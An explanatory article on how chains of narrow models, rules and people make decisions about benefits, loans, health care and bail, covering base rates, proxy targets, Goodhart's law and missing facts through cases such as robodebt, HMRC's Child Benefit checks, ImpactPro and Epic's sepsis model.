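# Extra review for narrow AI models in automated decision chains

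## How a chain of narrow models reaches a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to help officials and managers make them. Governments use it to decide whether to pay a benefit, banks to approve loans, insurers to set or end cover, and employers to pick applicants for interview. Often a case passes through a sequence of models, fixed rules and people, called a decision chain, before anything happens to the person concerned. An earlier step in the chain is upstream of a later one, and the downstream step takes the upstream step's output as its input.

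Many of the models in these chains are narrow, meaning that each does one task, such as reading a document or estimating one risk, and has no access to considerations outside its inputs. A model that estimates the chance of fraud from a claim form has no information about whether the claimant will lose their home if the payment stops, unless the form has a field for that. Every model in a chain can do its task well while the chain harms people it should have left alone. An organisation that runs many models cannot examine all of them with equal care, so it has to choose which ones to examine more closely.

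### From a record to an action

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the standard route from a person's record to a decision. A decision maker has some known facts about person i, called the inputs or features xᵢ, and wants to know an outcome Y, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a claim is fraudulent. Nobody knows Y at the time of the decision, so developers collect past cases for which they have both the features and the outcome, and fit a function f to them. For a new person, f(xᵢ) gives a prediction ŷᵢ. A decision rule then turns the prediction into an action D. In the simplest rule, D = 1 if ŷᵢ > τ and D = 0 otherwise, where the threshold τ is the score above which the chain acts.

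The model f does not determine the threshold τ. Two agencies could run the same fraud model but treat many people differently because one stops payments at a score of 0.3 and the other at 0.9. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction using the example of a bank. A learning algorithm analyses the transactions of customers who did and did not repay their loans. It produces a model, which outputs a new applicant's probability of repayment. The complete system combines that probability with any other considerations to decide who gets a loan. Testing only the model leaves the learning algorithm and the system's final decision untested.

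Britain's checks on Universal Credit advances show all the steps in a live system. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the official record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the model takes in claim data as requests arrive and estimates the probability that each is fraudulent. Its training target comes from the outcomes of past advances. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP does not tell the employee the risk rating or that the model made the referral, and it mixes in control cases to guard against bias.

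Other chains have no such employee. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 173 open-source projects in fields they matched to the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act. In 45 of the projects, a model's output drove a decision, and 36 of those 45 had no human step. Most processed the output before acting on it. For instance, a phishing detector might block an email only when the probability of an attack exceeds 80%. Because the projects are public code and many are built on general-purpose language models, the counts are better evidence of how programmers assemble chains than of what banks and agencies run.

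### What optimising means, and what it leaves out

To optimise a model, in the sense that matters here, is to choose its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside f) so that its average error on one target is as small as possible. In symbols, developers look for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ)),

where n is the number of past cases and L is the penalty for a wrong prediction. Anything the model's owner cares about has to enter through the target y, the features x or the penalty L. If it enters through none of them, it has no effect on the fit at all. The sum is also an average, so a gross error about one unusual claimant is a single term among thousands.

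The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls this way of making decision rules "predictive optimization". Officials choose a target and the weights come from the data, whereas under the traditional approach officials argue about which criteria should count and how heavily. Predictive optimization also differs from translating a written policy into software, and from training a model to imitate past human decisions, such as those of essay markers.

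There are good reasons to base decisions on a model's prediction. The choice of target is explicit, and anyone with the data can measure the model's accuracy. Rules made through discussion often fail to serve their purpose. The chapter cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang on American housing assistance, where authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially high rents and seldom explained why. Human officials are also inconsistent and biased, as Caetano and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a model applies one rule to everybody.

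First, a broader judgement could raise doubts about the target. A college that wants good students might train a model to predict grades. Grades are a stand-in target, a measurable quantity used in place of what the college cares about, and admission by predicted grades would favour applicants who take easy courses. An admissions officer can notice this while doing the job, but the procedure that fits the model cannot change its own target.

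A step can also miss facts that nobody planned for. The same chapter describes an assessment for a state-provided caregiver that used software with a field for foot problems. The assessor entered that the person had none, because the person was an amputee. Any step that accepts only predefined fields has this weakness, whether or not it uses machine learning. The software in this case seems to have applied fixed rules rather than learned from data.

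A prediction also leaves out the effects of the action. A model that estimates the risk of child abuse may not estimate how foster care would affect one child compared with another, which a caseworker has to weigh. Finally, a person who finds the file inconclusive can decline to decide and ask for another document. The simple threshold rule has only two outcomes and cannot postpone a decision, although developers can add deferral, which passes the case to a person or another model. A person may still judge badly. Caetano and colleagues treat front-line discretion as both a control that automation removes and a source of problems itself.

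### An invented benefits agency

One invented agency will serve for the arithmetic. Its numbers are made up and describe no real organisation. It handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are ineligible, and each claim goes through the same chain:

1. A document reader extracts the claimant's income from payslips and bank statements. It misreads income in 1% of claims.
2. A record matcher links the claim to the claimant's entries in other databases. It links 0.5% of claims to the wrong person.
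3. A risk scorer takes the income and the matched records and produces a score. At the agency's threshold it flags 80% of ineligible claims and 5% of eligible ones.
4. A rule suspends payment on every flag.
5. A clerk may lift the suspension.

The scorer's two rates apply to claims that reach it with correct inputs, and this paragraph assumes for now that all claims do. A flag on an eligible claim is a false positive, or wrong flag, and an ineligible claim that passes unflagged is a false negative.

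| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 1,600 | 400 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Eligible | 4,900 (false positives) | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,500 | 93,500 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are right, about 25%, so about three in four suspensions fall on someone who is entitled to the money. So few flags are right because the base rate, the share of ineligible claims among all claims, is only 2%. At that rate, the 5% of eligible claims that the scorer wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of ineligible claims that it catches. If 20% of claims were ineligible, the same scorer would produce 16,000 right flags and 4,000 wrong ones, and 80% of its flags would be right.

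Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The scorer classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be right 98% of the time. The scorer is still useful, because a flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be ineligible as a claim picked at random, but most of its flags are wrong. How much that matters depends on what a flag triggers. If it prompted a phone call, the 4,900 wrong flags would take up staff time. In this chain, they stop 4,900 people's payments until the clerk reviews their claims.

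DWP judges its advances model by a similar ratio. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent advances. DWP also sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, which lets it monitor false negatives. It counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the advance, so any mistakes by employees affect the measure too. The average hides differences between age groups. The model referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. DWP said it would retrain the model. People whom the model flagged and an employee then approved waited a median of only one extra day.

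### A real chain with immediate suspension

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, ran a chain much closer to the invented one. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a 2024 pilot in which the Home Office matched a sample of claimants against airline data and reported to HMRC those who appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. Experienced HMRC staff then checked payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in Britain and removed 12% of the matches. HMRC immediately suspended payment in the remaining cases and asked for evidence of residence. It found 61% of these claimants ineligible.

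The experienced staff were not available in time for the wider rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them to do upfront and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, again with immediate suspension. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee that about 23,700 of these had closed by late July 2026, with some 14,400 claimants confirmed eligible and 9,300, or 39%, ineligible. These proportions were roughly the reverse of the earlier ones.

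Moving the check probably explains only part of the difference. HMRC attributes the difference to its later decision to let people confirm eligibility by telephone without documents, and the data match had also unintentionally grown from one year of travel to five. The exercise still saved an estimated £60 million, but the chain suspended payments that an upfront check would have allowed to continue. HMRC has since restored that check and now gives claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed since the restart were ineligible.

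### Why the reader and the matcher look harmless

At the invented agency, the document reader gets income right in 99% of claims and the record matcher finds the right person in 99.5%. Across 100,000 claims, that leaves 1,000 with a false income and 500 with somebody else's records, and these look like all the others when they reach the scorer. Nobody at the agency would pick out either model as dangerous, because both are more accurate than the scorer, neither stops a payment, and each could honestly pass a supplier's test on its own task.

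The usual measures make such errors harder to find. Developers often grade document readers by character error rate, which treats all characters alike, as Lonkar (2026) points out in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. In one of Lonkar's examples, a reader turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00. The mistake amounts to three character edits, an error rate of only 0.15% on a page of 2,000 characters, but it raises the claimant's income tenfold. Lonkar proposes separate limits for critical fields such as amounts, signs and identifiers, so that a good average elsewhere cannot make up for errors in those fields. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often real systems make these mistakes. Lonkar also warns that no observed errors does not mean no risk. A test of 300 claims that finds no misread income is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a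 true error rate of about 1%, which is the invented reader's rate.

A matcher can link records correctly and still give a misleading result. Some Child Benefit claimants flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic and across the land border. The airline data showed their departure but no return, so the match marked them as possibly non-resident. Marks reports that 744 (90%) of the 826 Northern Ireland claimants who received enquiries were eligible. The Home Office had advised HMRC beforehand that travel data alone could not establish residence. The match was a reasonable starting point for further checks, but the way the chain used it caused problems.

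Australia's "robodebt" scheme failed at the same point. As Caetano and colleagues recount, officials had long compared tax and welfare records to find discrepancies, and a person then investigated some of them. From 2015, a discrepancy triggered a letter, then a debt if the recipient did not reply. The comparison assumed that people earned their income evenly over the year, which officials knew was often false. This assumption did limited damage while a person investigated the discrepancies. Without that investigation, it produced debts that the government agreed were invalid, and the government undertook to repay more than 750 million Australian dollars.

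The managers of the invented agency are in a similar position. They have three models with respectable test results and at least 4,900 wrong suspensions a year. They need to know how errors arise and grow along the chain, and which model to examine most closely when they cannot examine them all. They also need to know whether the clerk at the end, a second reader, or a fixed limit on what the chain may do would catch enough mistakes to be worth relying on.

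## When a model optimises a stand-in for the real goal

The invented agency wants its risk scorer to find ineligible claims. Its developers don't know the truth about every past claim, so they can only train the scorer on what a clerk entered in each case file when the case closed. If clerks enter "ineligible" whenever a suspended claimant fails to reply within a month, that label covers people who missed a letter as well as people who had no right to the money, and the scorer learns to predict both.

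### How the stand-in enters

Most stand-in targets arise because the model's owner has a goal that no database records, such as medical need or honesty. Developers look for a recorded quantity that tends to rise and fall with the goal, and they often take whichever is easiest to obtain, which *When is automated decision making legitimate?* calls a "target of convenience". Nothing in the data marks which part of that record reflects the goal, so training fits the model just as closely to the rest. For example, if people who have recently moved house miss more letters, a change of address will raise the agency's risk scores, and the developers' accuracy figures will improve.

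Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, set the goal beside the target for eight tools in use. Four of them show the pattern:

| Tool | Decision | What the owner wants to know | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Bail or release before trial | Risk of crime or of missing court | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated referrals within two years |
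| ImpactPro | Extra care for a patient | Medical risk | Health-care costs |
| Upstart | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |

The first three targets depend partly on what institutions do. Police choose where to patrol and whom to arrest, so a model that predicts re-arrest is partly predicting police decisions. Insurers' estimates of how long a patient will need nursing care, such as those from the nH Predict tool, raise the same problem if they use the length of past stays as a stand-in for need, because past decisions can alter that data too.

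HMRC's Child Benefit checks of 2025 are a recent example, though they used a data match rather than a trained model. The checks used a missing return flight as a proxy for living abroad, and this proxy was most visibly wrong in Northern Ireland.

### Why the highest scores carry the largest errors

Researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after a remark Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional form, selecting cases by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal form, the link between measure and goal fails at extreme values. In the causal form, the owner's intervention breaks the link. In the adversarial form, other people break it for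 their own ends, as when job applicants fill their CVs with words from the advertisement. The regressional form can occur without cheating or any change in the world, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

To see how it works, write the stand-in as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and follow normal distributions, the average value of the goal among cases with a measured value m is

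E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

Here E is the average and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, uses this formula to show how optimisation effort divides between the goal and the noise.

Suppose the invented agency ranks claims by how much it seems to be overpaying each week. True overpayments average zero, since some people are underpaid, and have a standard deviation of £30. Errors in the records also average zero, with a standard deviation of £40. The variances are 900 and 1,600, so the fraction in the formula is 900/2,500, or 0.36. A claim with an apparent overpayment of £100 therefore has an expected true overpayment of £36. The other £64 is expected error, even though the records are right on average across all claims.

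With a stricter threshold, the agency finds larger overpayments, but the errors grow in proportion. Among the top 10% of claims, the apparent overpayment averages £88, of which £32 is real and £56 is error. Among the top 1%, it averages £133, of which £48 is real and £85 is error. The ranking also becomes less informative near the top. The correlation between apparent and true overpayment is 0.6 across all claims but about 0.3 within the top 10%.

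*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats the regressional form as the easiest to correct, because a statistician can discount each score for the expected error. In the example, the agency would multiply every apparent overpayment by 0.36, so that it doesn't demand £100 where it should expect £36. But the agency would first have to know how large the errors are, and the discount would leave the claims in the same order, with the same people at the top of the list.

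The normal distribution is also a favourable assumption, because it makes huge errors very rare. Suppose the document reader misplaces a decimal point in 100 of the 100,000 claims, which adds £500 a week to each apparent overpayment. Hardly any other claim would show more than £250, so almost all the claims above that level would be misreadings, and their true overpayments would average about zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when this happens in general. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, stricter selection keeps improving the goal even as its correlation with the stand-in weakens. They also construct a case, with a thin-tailed goal and heavy-tailed errors (errors that are occasionally enormous), in which stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. They call for research on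 how common heavy tails are in real applications, which can't be determined from the theory.

### Cost in place of illness

Errors can fall mostly on one group, as they did in a well-documented American case, though the arithmetic so far treats them as random. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for extra care. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Wang and colleagues identify the tool as ImpactPro, made by Optum. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million Americans each year.

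The researchers had the tool's inputs, outputs and training target, as well as the patients' later health records. Outsiders rarely get all of these. Their main sample was 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score qualified automatically for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th percentile. The tool did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending over the following year.

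At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff for automatic qualification with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. The Black share of patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

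The tool predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to incur $35,541 in costs and White patients $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and work, and to discrimination and distrust in medical care. Because the tool used predicted spending as a stand-in for need, it treated Black patients' lower spending as lower need.

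To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
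| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on one another's targets, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the choice among them almost doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The drawback was that the model of chronic conditions found fewer of the expensive patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost target with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this change in an experiment on the company's data and planned to include it in a later version of the product. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still listed ImpactPro among tools in use, with health-care costs as its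 target.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* questions the usual account of this case, suggesting that the health systems may have wanted to reduce spending and cared little whose health improved. If so, cost would have been the right target for a goal many people would reject. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the programme's purpose. A developer can replace a poor stand-in but needs the model's owner to change the goal itself.

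### Averaged income in Australia

Robodebt had the same fault without any machine learning. Entitlement to Australian benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the benefits agency calculated some debts from averaged tax-office income, according to Services Australia, which is now responsible for the payments. The average stood in for what the person had earned while claiming.

Someone might claim benefit for the first 13 fortnights of a year, truthfully report no earnings, and then work for the other 13 at A$2,000 a fortnight. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore adds A$1,000 of income that the person never had to each fortnight on benefit. If each dollar of income reduced the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), the calculation would show a debt of A$6,500, when the true debt is zero. The average is also A$1,000 too low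 in each working fortnight, so the income errors cancel over the year. But the person claimed no benefit in those fortnights, so only the errors that create debt enter the calculation.

The scheme ran until late 2019, and the Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. It wrongly took money from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the scheme affected more than 440,000 people and that total redress is about A$2.4 billion, of which A$1.76 billion was cancelled and refunded debt. The government had promoted the scheme as a way to recover A$1.7 billion.

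The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable" way to determine entitlement, and the commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". According to The Independent's report on the findings, officials pressed ahead despite knowing that the scheme was unlawful. A review of the target would have helped only if somebody with the power to stop the scheme had acted on it.

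### Whether to predict individuals at all

Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from cases like the American one. They argue that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular system is acceptable. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing a decision about that person on the prediction. Robodebt does not meet this definition, and a model used to detect fraud in a current claim fits it only loosely.

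The mismatch between target and goal is one of seven objections that Wang and colleagues raise. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. For example, a student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, in which case extra tutoring would not help. The remaining objections are that training data seldom match the people the system is used on, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that a proper appeals process uses up the promised savings, and that people adapt their behaviour to the score. Developers sell these tools as accurate, fair and efficient, and Wang and colleagues contend that the objections defeat those claims on their own terms.

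Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible applications. They chose eight for close study because the decisions were serious and the tools were widely used, and they found support for all seven objections in every one. More than half of those 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for a life-insurance tool. They blame this largely on companies' secrecy, which is plausible, but the case against some tools is still much weaker than the case against COMPAS. The eight tools also can't show how a typical tool performs, because they were chosen for their consequences.

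Wang and colleagues' position is also narrower than their title suggests. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday. They ask for more justification when the consequences are severe, the person cannot go elsewhere, or the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative would cause serious harm. One alternative they suggest for scarce goods, such as college places, is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

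Defenders of prediction can answer that a better target often repairs the harm. Obermeyer and colleagues could find and measure the fault in the tool they studied because its target was explicit. They removed most of the measured bias by changing only the target, and they conclude that biases of this kind are fixable. Human decision-makers use stand-ins too, and seldom write them down. Interviewers use their impression of a candidate as a stand-in for performance at work, and Narayanan (2025) concedes in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that traditional interviews are not very effective either. Doctors did little to correct the tool's cost-based scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

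This answer depends on whether a better measure exists. Hospitals already held diagnoses and test results, which the researchers could use instead of cost. Even these are imperfect, because patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses. There is no comparable record of unreported crimes, so the developers of a bail tool can only choose among measures based on arrests. The case for repair is therefore strong where somebody can check the goal directly, at least for a sample of people. Otherwise, there is more force to the demand that developers justify building the model at all.

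### Why accuracy tests miss a wrong target

Developers normally test a model on past cases that they kept out of training. Those cases carry the same target as the rest. For a prediction f, the distance from the goal splits into two parts:

f − G = (f − M) + (M − G).

The test measures only the first part. More data and better methods can reduce that part, but not the second. A model that predicted M perfectly would get a perfect score on the test and still be wrong about the goal by exactly ξ. Checking each group separately does not help if the check uses the same target, as the similar costs of Black and White patients showed.

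At the invented agency, 1,600 of the 6,500 flags are right and 4,900 are wrong. Suppose one in ten of the wrongly suspended people never replies, and clerks therefore record 490 eligible claims as ineligible. The agency's files will then show 2,090 correct flags, or 32%, instead of the true 25%. A new scorer that was better at finding people who do not answer letters would appear even more accurate.

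Bias audits can leave the same gap. Narayanan reports that vendors of hiring software advertise such audits, but knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its scores predict job performance. In one of the few outside tests of such tools, journalists found that Retorio, a video-interview product, gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool could treat every group equally in an audit and still score candidates on irrelevant details like this.

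A reviewer who wants to find a wrong target has to ask about matters outside the usual test report:

- What does the owner want to know, in words that do not refer to the data, and which recorded quantity stands in for it?
- Who creates that record, and what apart from the goal can change it? For arrests the answer includes patrols, and for medical costs it includes access to a doctor.
- Do people with equal scores fare equally on a second measure that the model did not train on? Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap in illness this way.
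- Who would enter or leave the selected group if the developers used another defensible target?
- How many of the highest-scoring cases are there because of an error in the record?
- Does the planned action help with the problem that the score predicts?
- If the target does match the owner's goal, would the people affected accept that goal?

Several of these questions require someone to find out the truth in a sample of cases, which need not cost much. If the invented agency picked 400 flagged claims at random and investigated each one fully, phoning or visiting the people who had not replied, it would learn the share of correct flags to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 25% from the 32% in its files.

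## What a narrow model cannot see, and whether human judgement does better

A model with a well-chosen target can still be wrong about a person because its inputs leave out a relevant fact. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula uses a professor's age, academic subject and introversion score to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learned from his doctor that he had just broken his leg would disregard the formula.

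Meehl thought that real broken legs were rare and that experts were too ready to see them, so the example favours human judgement less than it seems to. Whether a person improves a chain's decisions depends on how often they recognise a real exception and how often they imagine one.

### Missing facts, changed populations and rare cases

The cinema formula fails because it lacks a decisive fact. The invented agency's risk scorer would fail in the same way if it flagged a claimant for sending no payslips and had no field for the hospital stay that explains it. A score is an average over everyone with the same inputs. In symbols,

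P(Y = 1 | x) = Σ P(Y = 1 | x, v) × P(v | x),

where x stands for the inputs, v is the missing fact, and the sum runs over its possible values. If the professor has a newly broken leg on one evening in 1,000, that evening lowers the average by only about 0.1 percentage points. The formula can be well calibrated, meaning that he goes out on 90% of the evenings to which it gives 90%, and still be useless on the evening of the accident.

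A model that has all the relevant inputs can also make mistakes when the population it scores differs from the one in its training data, a problem statisticians call distribution shift. Suppose the agency trained its scorer when most claimants earned a monthly salary, and income that jumped from week to week often meant concealed work. If many claimants then become delivery couriers, such jumps become normal, but the scorer will keep treating them as suspicious until someone retrains it.

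Other cases are rare. A claimant might foster four children and receive a back-payment from a foreign pension. Every fact is in the file and the population has not changed, but the training data contain almost nobody similar, so the model bases the score on people who resemble the claimant in only one respect or another.

None of this necessarily makes the score less extreme, because an ordinary score does not measure how much evidence lies behind it. Logistic regression, a common method for risk scores, adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds. Suppose the odds of ineligibility start at 1 to 50 and double with each £100 of unexplained income. At £500 the probability is 39%. At £1,500 it is 99.8%, even if no past claim had more than £500 and the developers have no idea what claims above that amount are like. Models built from decision trees instead put every claim beyond the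 last dividing line into one group, so a very unusual claim gets the same score as the less unusual claims there.

A clerk does not necessarily judge these cases better. The clerk knows about the hospital stay only if someone mentions it, and has probably seen no more foreign pensions than the model was trained on. A clerk may notice the couriers before anyone retrains the scorer, but may just as easily keep applying an old rule of thumb.

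### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scored hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerted staff to those at risk. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested this first version on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals from December 2018 to October 2019. Of these stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

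The model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also noticed many of the cases, and the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the discrepancy to how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each from when a clinician intervened, so the model was partly predicting what doctors had already recognised. Its target was a proxy for sepsis, and we cannot tell from the Michigan result how much of the drop came from using the model in a new hospital.

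*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one clinical definition of sepsis to 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four. The definition was the same everywhere and the model's coefficients were fixed, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the differences came from the hospitals and their patients.

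Epic's second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital train the model on its own past patients. It outperformed the original on every measure at all four sites. To compare sites, the researchers set the threshold at each site to the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
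| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even after training the model locally. The model did worse at Michigan and Oregon, where the study covered only specialist centres with more complicated patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital.

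Most alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. The second version also gives no usable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, and this affected 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. The study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

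### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have compared human judgement with models for decades. People usually do as well as the models or worse, even though they can consider parts of a case that the models miss.

Meehl's book compared experts with formulas in about 20 studies, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that fixed procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the procedures did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which favour the formula where it is cheaper. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, even though one would expect an interview to reveal facts the formula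 leaves out, such as a broken leg.

The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting an individual's behaviour from group statistics. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that an individual may differ from the group, but anyone who departs from the 80% estimate needs a reason that predicts better than the group rate.

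In the cinema example, overrides made for poor reasons outweigh the one made for a good reason. Over 1,000 evenings the formula is right about 900 times. A friend overrides it on the one evening when the professor's leg is broken, and on 20 others when he merely seems tired. The broken-leg override gains one correct prediction. If tiredness has no bearing on whether he goes out, he still goes on 18 of the other 20 evenings, so the friend makes 18 right predictions wrong and corrects two. Overall, the friend's overrides leave 15 fewer correct predictions than the formula alone.

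These studies mostly compare a formula with an expert working separately. In many decision chains, however, the person sees the model's output and can override it. Researchers have studied that arrangement most closely in bail hearings.

### Judges, bail and the outcomes nobody sees

An American bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial by making a narrow prediction about whether that person, if released, will miss court or be arrested again. Nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if free, which makes it hard to compare judges with models even on a prediction this narrow. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. Lenders have it with rejected applicants, and the invented agency has it with the 93,500 claims it never flags.

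Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. Judges release 80 of them, and 16 (20%) miss court. The judges jailed the other 20 because they seemed unreliable, and eight of those would have missed court. If all 100 had been released, 24% would therefore have missed court, but a researcher who evaluated the model only on the released defendants would expect 20%. If the judges had instead jailed people for irrelevant reasons, the rate for all 100 would be about the same as the rate for those released. The researcher cannot tell which happened from the released defendants' records alone.

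In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of cases to judges in New York City. Because strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, the researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released and let a model jail the riskiest of them until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew the outcome for everyone who remained free. This method cannot show what would happen if the model freed people whom even the lenient judges jailed. For a wider simulation, they used released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. The simulation suggested that a model could cut crime (mainly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

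That comparison is between a model and judges who never saw its score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 62 judges who did see one, across 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

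An override can reflect a preference as well as a prediction. A lenient judge may agree that a defendant is risky and release them anyway. To remove this difference, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge j with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

ΔMⱼ = Mⱼ − M_alg(Rⱼ).

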